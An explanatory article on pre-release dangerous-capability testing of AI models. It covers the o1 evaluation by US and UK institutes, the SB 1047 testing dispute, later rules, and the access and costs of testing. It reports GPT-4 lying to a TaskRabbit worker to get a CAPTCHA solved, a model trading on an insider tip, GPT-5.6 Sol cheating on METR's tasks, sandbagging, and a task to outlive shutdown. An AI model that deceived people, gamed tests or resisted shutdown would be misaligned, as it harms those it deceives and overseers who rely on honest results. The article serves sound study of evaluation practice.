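# What small dangerous-capability test suites prove about testing AI models before release

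## What dangerous-capability tests are, with one suite described in full

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding an untrained person through work with a pathogen. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests, and so do government institutes and independent research groups. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, done before the company releases the model to the public. Testers usually use a test suite, which is a fixed set of tasks or questions in one domain, such as 40 hacking challenges. Supporters of laws requiring such testing also cite the existing suites as a feasibility demonstration, a working example meant to refute the claim that nobody could meet the requirement.

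*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what a model could do, from alignment evaluations, which measure its propensity to do harm. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published by the British government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025), describes a test of propensity. Researchers wanted to know whether a language model would trade on inside information, since nobody doubted that it could place a trade. They put it in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, and then gave it an insider tip. It traded on the tip 70% of the time.

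Tests of safeguards instead measure how hard a user must work to get past a model's refusals and filters, and the result is often a length of time. The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that testers had once needed minutes to find a general way round a model's safety rules, but several hours with a later generation. Capability testers want to test models without those protections, because a model that refuses a task gets the same zero score as one that cannot do it.

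Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if it has the abilities to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or its own behaviour goes wrong. Under that rule, a developer can defend a model's release by showing that it lacks those abilities, without proving anything about its inclinations or filters. This defence is called the inability argument, and low test scores are important evidence for it. Developers and governments also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said stronger safeguards apply.

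### Formats and domains

The quickest format is the question set. UK AISI, for example, put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. At the institute, a second model marks open-ended answers using a scheme that specialists wrote, and its marks are checked against human ones.

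In an agent task, the model has to act, so testers give it software, called a scaffold, that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Hacking tests are often "capture the flag" challenges, in which the tester hides a string of characters, the flag, somewhere in a target system. The model succeeds if it finds the string and submits it, which a program can check.

Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with the tools they already had, such as internet search. The difference is the uplift. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy, a measurable task that stands in for the real activity. Question sets and agent tasks are also proxies, but they are less like the real activity. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. The institute treats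 these tests as a way to find where slower methods are needed, such as red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand.

Most suites fall into three domains. Biology suites test laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and often chemistry too. Cyber suites run from single challenges to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must chain many steps together. Autonomy suites test what a model can do unsupervised. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined the central worry in this domain as "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that a model acquires resources, copies itself and adapts to new obstacles. Tests of software engineering and AI research usually belong to this domain too. Their results are often reported as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long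 it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

In all three domains the score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. If they do too little (under-elicitation), the measured ability will be lower than what a determined user could reach. A model might also underperform strategically, which researchers call sandbagging, and it could do so selectively if it recognised that it was being tested (evaluation awareness). Contamination, where the questions or answers are in the model's training data or within its reach during the test, usually inflates the score.

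### How the practice began

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside research group, to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. The tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server, and hiding traces of its own activity, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). ARC ran GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it execute code and delegate work to copies of itself, and found it ineffective at replicating.

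In one famous episode, GPT-4 got a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software, after telling the worker that it had a vision impairment. The model had a lot of help. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, the team's leader, Beth Barnes, explained that a person had acted as the model's web browser and clicked where it directed. Testers also sometimes picked the best of several outputs or corrected particular mistakes, to estimate what the model might do after further training. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) likewise describes the handoff to other people as heavily engineered.

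OpenAI acknowledged that ARC could not train the model further on the tasks and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of the released model would need experiments with both the final version and further training. ARC's evaluation team later became METR, an independent organisation that has continued the work. METR's list of evaluations runs from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

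In May 2023, a paper by Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities turned a one-off exercise into a general programme. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence to self-proliferation, and wanted test results to inform decisions about training, release and security. They also recommended that governments mandate outside audits. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and warned that companies could release risky models if they trusted the results too much.

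Governments took up the idea in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's statement as chair, reports that ten countries, the European Union and ten companies agreed that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, including tests for harmful capabilities. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues published Google DeepMind's first suite. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), it tested Gemini models in five areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

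### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

In late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart, US AISI, jointly tested OpenAI's o1. They gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released the model on December 5. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the exercise but leaves out the results, which the institutes published on December 18.

The scores are long out of date. METR estimated, as Understanding AI reported, that o1 could perform tasks that take a person about 40 minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could perform tasks that take a person 12 hours. The case is still useful because it is unusually fully documented. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the agent's design, the limits on each attempt, and many results task by task.

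Both institutes ran o1 in the same kind of loop. At each step, the testing software sent the model a prompt with the task, a description of the tools and a record of everything so far. The software turned the model's reply into a command, ran it inside an isolated virtual environment and added the output to the next prompt. This continued until the model finished the task or used up its allowance. The tools varied by domain and included a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and, for hacking, a program for taking apart compiled software. Staff first tried the set-up on practice tasks, read the transcripts, fixed problems, and then ran the full suites, in two rounds. The fixes were needed because this version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output.

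US AISI tested hacking with Cybench, a public collection of 40 capture-the-flag challenges that Stanford researchers took from four professional-level competitions. Each model made ten attempts at each challenge. An attempt ended when the model submitted the flag or had sent 100 messages, with one tool call per message. The main measure was Pass@10, the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. o1 solved 18 of the 40, and the best of the four older models that the institutes ran for comparison solved 14.

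Pass@10 is deliberately generous because one success is enough when a user can easily check for it. o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models solved. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in only one, but pass@10 counts all three equally. Averaged over single attempts, o1's success rate was 35%, compared with 30% for the best comparison model. Cybench also records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. No model solved a challenge that took that team more than 75 minutes.

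UK AISI used 47 challenges of its own. Fifteen came from a public competition, and the results of human entrants helped in judging their difficulty. In-house and outside specialists wrote the other 32 privately to capture plausible kinds of misuse and reduce the risk of contamination. Reviewers rated each challenge on a scale of skill: technical non-expert (level 1), apprentice with one to three years in the profession (level 2), practitioner (level 3), expert (level 4), and nation state (levels 5 and 6). Typical tasks were forging a security certificate or escaping from a walled-off part of a file system. The prompts gave little more than the flag's location.

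At the two lower levels, o1 scored 79% and 36%, behind the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 90% and 46%. The technical report's opening summary gives o1 46% at apprentice level, the same as Claude, but this looks like a slip because the results chapter and the web summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, both give 36%. The 36% is not a simple share of challenges solved, since there were 13 apprentice-level challenges and 36% of 13 is not a whole number.

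Only US AISI published its biology results; UK AISI withheld its own. US AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public set on practical research tasks: reading DNA sequences, planning molecular cloning, troubleshooting protocols, and interpreting figures and tables. o1 scored below PhD-level experts in every category except tables. It scored considerably higher on sequences when it had bioinformatics software. It matched the experts on cloning when the testers asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer.

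The testers also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without answer choices to check whether the models were getting answers by elimination. Scores generally fell, but many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. A multiple-choice format would have hidden these near misses.

To test AI development skills, US AISI gave the models nine machine-learning problems from a public benchmark, MLAgentBench, and scored them on a scale where 0% is the starting solution and 100% is the best human solution. UK AISI used 14 families of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. Some directly concern autonomy, including one in which the agent had to leave behind a program that kept working after the testers shut the agent down, while an adversary tried to stop it. o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts but solved 57% of the task's variants at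 least once in ten tries.

| Test | Run by | Measure | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 challenges | US AISI | Pass@10 | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK AISI | Pass@10 | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK AISI | Pass@10 | 36% | 46% |
| Machine-learning problems | US AISI | Average score | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | Pass@1 | 50% | 67% |
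| Machine learning | UK AISI | Pass@1 | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | Pass@1 | 57% | 58% |

The institutes concluded that o1 performed about as well as models already on the market, except on the cryptography challenges, and cautioned that the smaller gaps may fall within the margin of error.

### What the institutes said the results do not show

The technical report opens with a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether o1, or any part of it, was safe or appropriate for release. The institutes had measured only some capabilities, at one point in time, in a version that did not have all the protections planned for the public model. Judging the size or likelihood of a risk would require evidence on many things they had not examined.

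The testers expected the scores to understate what o1 could do, because users would have more time to learn how to get the best out of it and because the testers had spent far less on each task than a human would cost for the same work. UK AISI had tried only one agent design in its hacking tests, and said it could not assess the upper limit of the model's abilities.

The tests provided little coverage of the highest-stakes capabilities. Only two of the British hacking challenges reached expert level, and none reached nation-state level. No automated test covered social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) or knowledge of critical infrastructure. On biology, US AISI was still unsure how the scores translated into real-world risk and suggested that uplift studies in a working laboratory would be a better guide.

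None of this was specific to o1. UK AISI had written in February 2024 that its goal was not to designate any system as "safe", and in *Early lessons* it judged that the science was not yet mature enough for independent tests to serve as certification.

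## How test results are used to argue that testing rules are workable

In 2024, the year the institutes tested o1, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill to require the largest developers to run safety tests. Supporters pointed out that those companies had already promised to do so. The bill's author and a prominent opponent argued about this in public letters, which makes SB 1047 the clearest case of existing tests being used to argue that a testing rule is workable.

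### The dispute over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and later versions covered only those that also cost more than $100 million to train. The extreme harms it addressed were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, similar damage from a model acting largely on its own, and anything comparably grave.

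Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the US House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the bill based its liability provisions on guidance that did not yet exist, and that developers lacked the standardized evaluations they would need to confirm "with confidence" that a system could cause a critical harm. She doubted what the tests could establish, but did not claim that nobody could run them. She also had other objections, including the bill's effect on freely downloadable models.

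Wiener (2024) replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He described the bill's core requirement as making the largest labs perform the safety evaluations "they have repeatedly committed to perform". The companies had made those commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. He answered the complaint about missing standards by saying that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had just issued a detailed draft on managing the misuse of advanced models. The bill referred to outside standards so that its requirements could change as the field did. He wrote that legislators would never enact anything if they insisted on waiting until standards were completely clear.

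The two were partly addressing different questions. A company's promise to run tests is good evidence that it thinks it can run them, and draft guidance suggests that officials have some idea of what good practice looks like. But neither shows that a test gives the right answer, which is what Lofgren doubted.

Wiener also used testing as evidence of danger. He quoted an expert who had tested a model for help with biological weapons and thought such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" within a year. Here a reader has to trust the expert's finding as well as believe that the test took place. But the finding is that a model can help, which is easier to support than a finding that it can't.

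*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on the website of the campaign for the bill, repeated that many leading developers already did similar testing. It also reassured open-source developers that they could publish a model's full workings as long as they ran safety tests and reasonably determined that it lacked certain highly hazardous capabilities. That reassurance is useful only if tests can support the conclusion that a model lacks a capability, which is harder to establish than that it has one.

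Legislators amended the bill substantially in mid-August. Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, credited the changes with adding flexibility and clarity but still opposed the bill (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and repeated that evaluations were significantly underdeveloped. For weapons of mass destruction, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them, a policy that doesn't depend on testing models.

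Two days later, the AI developer Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". Anthropic was assessing the whole bill, as a well-funded developer that already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required. The quoted claim was only about feasibility. Anthropic also thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain.

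Anthropic was closer to Lofgren on the state of the science than the quotation suggests. In the same letter, it described AI safety as a nascent field whose best practices were still a matter of original research, and suggested that detailed rules might make more sense in two or three years. But Anthropic thought a flexible law would push companies to invest in that research. It also wanted to require companies to be honest about their test results, which outsiders had no way to verify.

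The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements "premature". The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Newsom vetoed it a month later, which left the argument about testing unresolved. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of how people used them, which he thought might give the public a false sense of security. Lofgren welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), saying any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

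### What the bill asked a test to prove

Whether existing tests show that a rule is workable depends on what the rule requires, and SB 1047 required much less in August than in February.

The original text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The developer also had to include a safety margin and allow for modifications after training, such as new tools or the removal of safeguards. A developer that made the determination before training had to certify its basis under penalty of perjury.

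A developer that could not make the determination could still proceed, but it had to write a protocol naming the specific tests and results that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability. The testing had to include further training by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities. After training the model, the developer had to run the tests and see whether it could now make the determination. If it still couldn't, it needed safeguards before release, and it could not release the model at all if an unreasonable risk remained.

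Existing tests fell well short of this. The o1 exercise did not connect hacking scores to the chance of a $500 million attack. Without that connection, a developer can't say which score would rule out the capability, let alone add a margin. The testers of GPT-4 could not train the model further, so they could not run the experiment the bill specified. The institutes' disclaimers about o1 would have barred using their results as a safety determination.

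The first draft let a developer make the determination if its model would perform worse, on all the relevant benchmarks, than a model that had already qualified or that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. This shortcut would have helped companies behind the leaders, but not the developers of models that set new records, which were the models legislators worried about most.

The standard then softened in stages. In an intermediate draft, the California Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability. It also made the determination optional, with lighter duties for developers who made it. A California Assembly committee proposed amendments that dropped this exemption and added outside audits. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence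 Models Act* (2024), required a testing procedure that took "reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model posed an unreasonable risk.

| | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the tests | Can the developer reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, with a safety margin? | Is the model reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm? |
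| Changes after training | Testing must include further training by outside experts | The protocol must describe how testing assesses the risk |
| Outside guidance | Implement all applicable guidance | Consider applicable guidance |
| Record of tests | Enough detail for others to replicate the procedure | The same, recorded "as and when reasonably possible" |
| Outside check | Third-party audits "as appropriate" | Independent audit every year from 2026 |

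Developers could have met most of the requirements in the bill's final version with tests like those of 2024, by running a suite, keeping a record and explaining their reasoning. Tests that used private tasks, such as most of UK AISI's hacking challenges, would have been awkward to replicate. But the bill did not require developers to publish test records, so an auditor could have repeated a private test.

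The final version also listed factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. One was whether the developer's safety protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of similarly powerful models. This factor was not conclusive, but it made compliance much easier to demonstrate, because courts would judge developers partly against current industry practice. The drawback is that a developer's weak tests would compare well if every other company's tests were also weak.

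Lofgren's objection therefore lost some of its force between February and August. Developers no longer had to prove that a hazardous capability was absent, but they still could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. A company that relied on low scores to meet that condition would be making the inability argument.

### From "it can be done" to "it works"

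Written out in full, the feasibility argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers and government institutes have tested advanced models for dangerous capabilities before release.
2. The proposed rule asks developers for testing of the same kind.
3. The developers that the rule covers have the access, staff and money that such testing takes.
4. Those developers can therefore comply with the rule.

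The tests of GPT-4 and o1, though limited, establish the first premise. The second premise is doubtful for the February draft of SB 1047, because those testers had not ruled out a hazardous capability and did not claim to have. It is much more plausible for the August version. Anthropic vouched for something like the third premise, but only for companies like itself.

One completed test suite refutes the claim that nobody can test AI models for dangerous capabilities, whether or not the suite was cheap, typical or useful. The argument becomes unclear when people move from "testing is possible" to "testing works", because "testing works" can mean at least four things.

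"Workable" can mean that testers are able to get access to the model, put it through the tasks and have a score before release. The o1 exercise shows that they can.

Calling testing rules workable can mean that the tests measure the capability. For that to be true, scores have to track what a determined user could get the model to do, so that a low score is good evidence of low ability. Completing a test can't establish this, so researchers need to compare scores with other evidence, such as the results of a more thorough attempt to draw out the same model's abilities or an experiment with people doing the real task.

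Someone who calls testing rules workable might also mean that the tests catch danger in time. Even an accurate test fails to do this if the result comes after the harm, the suite leaves out the dangerous ability, or the model gains the ability after testing through better tools. Judging this claim would require a record of the dangers that tests warned about and the ones they missed. A single test of a model that turned out to be roughly as capable as its competitors provides almost no evidence for or against it.

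Finally, "workable" can mean that test results change decisions, so that somebody delays a release, adds a safeguard or tightens security when they would not have done so otherwise. Accurate, timely results don't guarantee this, because a company can read them and carry on as planned. Even a crude test might prompt useful precautions. The published account of the o1 exercise contains no recommendation about whether to release the model.

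Wiener and Anthropic made the first of these claims. Neither wrote that a low score would show a model to be safe. Anthropic did say that safety protocols like its own could greatly reduce the risk of misuse, but such protocols include safeguards and security as well as tests. Wiener described the bill as requiring developers to test for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps if they found any. That description emphasizes positive findings, which tests support best.

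Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained this asymmetry in a 2024 paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. If a model breaks into a system during a test, the result sets a lower bound on its capabilities. If it fails, the testers may not have found the right prompt or tool. Barnett and Thiergart concluded that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, reliably forecast those of future models, or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. They accepted that, with enough effort, testers could assess some risks of misuse. They recommended continuing evaluations but not making them the main way of ensuring safety.

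The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related "evaluation gap", in which a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. These criticisms concern measurement and timely warning. They don't challenge the claim that developers can run the tests, since the critics' evidence came from tests that people had run.

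Wiener's reply about waiting for standards still has force against all this, because it doesn't require the tests to be accurate. The law often demands care where no technical standard exists. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of an early draft, cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. Anthropic likewise saw the final bill partly as a clarification of existing liability law. Waiting also has risks. In a 2025 analysis, California Assembly staff quoted an earlier warning from the International AI Safety Report that acting early on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities jumped.

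Whether a testing rule helps depends largely on what a company would do without it. If the company would release the model anyway, even a test that catches only some dangers is an improvement, as long as someone acts on the result. If it would otherwise have held the model back or kept strong safeguards, a reassuring score from a weak test could make things worse. Neither the exchange of letters nor the existence of the tests settles which case is more likely.

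### What later rules require

California tried again with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't specify a test suite or a passing score, or make release depend on one. Anthropic endorsed it partly because it would formalise what leading companies already did.

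The law is built around existing practice, so its feasibility is very easy to show. It also partly addresses Anthropic's complaint that companies could mislead the public about their results. But a company can comply fully by following its framework and honestly describing a poor test, so widespread compliance would not show whether the tests measured the right thing.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Lofgren had objected that standardized evaluations did not exist. The Act imposes the duty first and lets its content develop with the field, much as Wiener had proposed. But "state of the art" means only the best methods available, and those can still miss a dangerous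 capability.

The American federal government chose a voluntary system. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is above the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".

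Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners", who get it early to strengthen their defences. An earlier outline had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Washington Technology concluded that the administration wanted to see what advanced models could do without setting up a formal approval process.

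The order uses test results for a different purpose than SB 1047 does. A high score can be useful without stopping a release, because agencies and operators of critical infrastructure can use it as a warning to prepare. The timing of that warning matters most, and 30 days is a short time to test a model and repair the systems it can break into.

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized the tests. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that an official did not immediately explain what the metrics were or how the government would report results. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework around them is not classified, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had not published it, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Two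 days later, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt those models. On September 10, CBS News reported that the framework was still not public.

There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, and a detailed hacking benchmark might help attackers. But secrecy also makes the framework weaker evidence that testing is feasible, because outsiders can see that the government says it has a test and can't check what it measures or how well.

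Mingyan Liu makes a similar criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA's director has authority over both the standard and whether a model meets it, and nobody outside can catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. This would take extra time and money, but Liu considers it feasible to check the tests this way because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

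At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. The companies also promised minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day.

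These controls mostly concern how models behave. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes them as monitoring the alignment of models and ensuring that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor could also examine a company's capability tests, but the published deadlines don't require it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet looked at any test results.

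## What it takes to run the tests: time, access, money and containment

The joint test of o1 showed that two government institutes could test one model before its release. A testing law would need someone to do this for every major model, usually against a deadline. Evaluators now have a fair amount of practice. METR lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them produced with the model's developer. It published the two most recent, on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on the days the companies announced those models. In the spring and summer of 2026, UK AISI published hacking evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

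### Time and access

Outside testers usually get a few weeks at most. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release. One company reported more than three weeks and another more than two. Typical periods were presumably shorter. The 30 days that Executive Order 14409 offers the American government is generous by comparison.

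A few weeks is enough to run an existing suite but leaves little time to build one. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that building its suites had taken its staff thousands of hours. A rule that lets testers reuse their tasks is therefore much easier to meet than one that requires new tasks for each model.

Testers now get better access than ARC had to GPT-4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI provided a guide to setting up its own coding scaffold and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR still did not get a measurement it considered robust, because the model cheated so often that its score depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

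OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes similar arrangements for GPT-5. Groups testing whether the model could help with biology and hacking used it both with and without its safeguards. By default, OpenAI gives outsiders versions intended for the public, but it provides deeper access when it thinks an evaluation needs it.

Further training is much harder for outsiders. For the launch of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could make it, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. It then asked outside groups, including METR, to review its methods and results. OpenAI said few organisations outside the major developers had the infrastructure and expertise to repeat the work. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the training process. The case suggests that few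 outside experts could have done the further training that SB 1047's first draft required.

Testers can also lose access for political reasons. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on September 22. An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The administration later reversed the request, according to an October 11 Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 had gone ahead in the meantime. If British law had required UK AISI to test those models first, the two companies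 could not have satisfied both governments.

### Staff and money

Testers' budgets are easier to find than the cost of a single testing campaign. METR's *Updates* reports that the organisation raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That money also funds research on monitoring, incidents and AI systems that improve themselves, so the total is a poor guide to what one evaluation costs. UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. These resources are substantial for a nonprofit or a new public body, but they look modest beside the training costs of more than $100 million that brought a model under SB 1047.

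Developers often cover some of the cost of testing. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and computing power from the companies. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or in credits for using its models, and says the payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline it but may still rely on the developer for computing power, which matters because a larger computing budget can raise a model's score. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that reduces the computing needed by ending a test once its estimate is precise or stable enough.

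Access to unreleased models also makes testers attractive targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of the keys it used to access public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, an evaluator that handles unreleased models has to pay for security as well as researchers.

The largest developers seem able to meet these requirements. Finding enough qualified testers is probably harder. OpenAI says more organisations need to be able to do credible assessments, which requires specialised expertise and stable funding.

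### Who decides what the public sees

OpenAI's contracts require testers to get its written approval before publishing, according to excerpts the company has released. The contracts also class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the evaluation only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR still thought the arrangement was an excellent step forward, because a company will share more technical detail if it knows the details won't leak.

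The US government has restricted its own testers. US AISI, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The next month, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted.

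Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two senior White House officials in response to the reports. He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Despite the pause, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability in July. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the California Democrat Ro Khanna (2026) cited that assessment but complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also described unstable leadership. The administration had removed one director four days after he started in April, and his successor resigned in July after three months. CAISI could evidently still run tests in these conditions, but other researchers can't check results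 it doesn't publish, and a testing law that relied on CAISI would be exposed to the same turnover.

### Testers inside the companies

Since October 2026, the two leading American developers have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require some redactions.

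Those redactions can be extensive. In October METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether they affected its findings. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement much more than readers of the o1 report, which showed results task by task.

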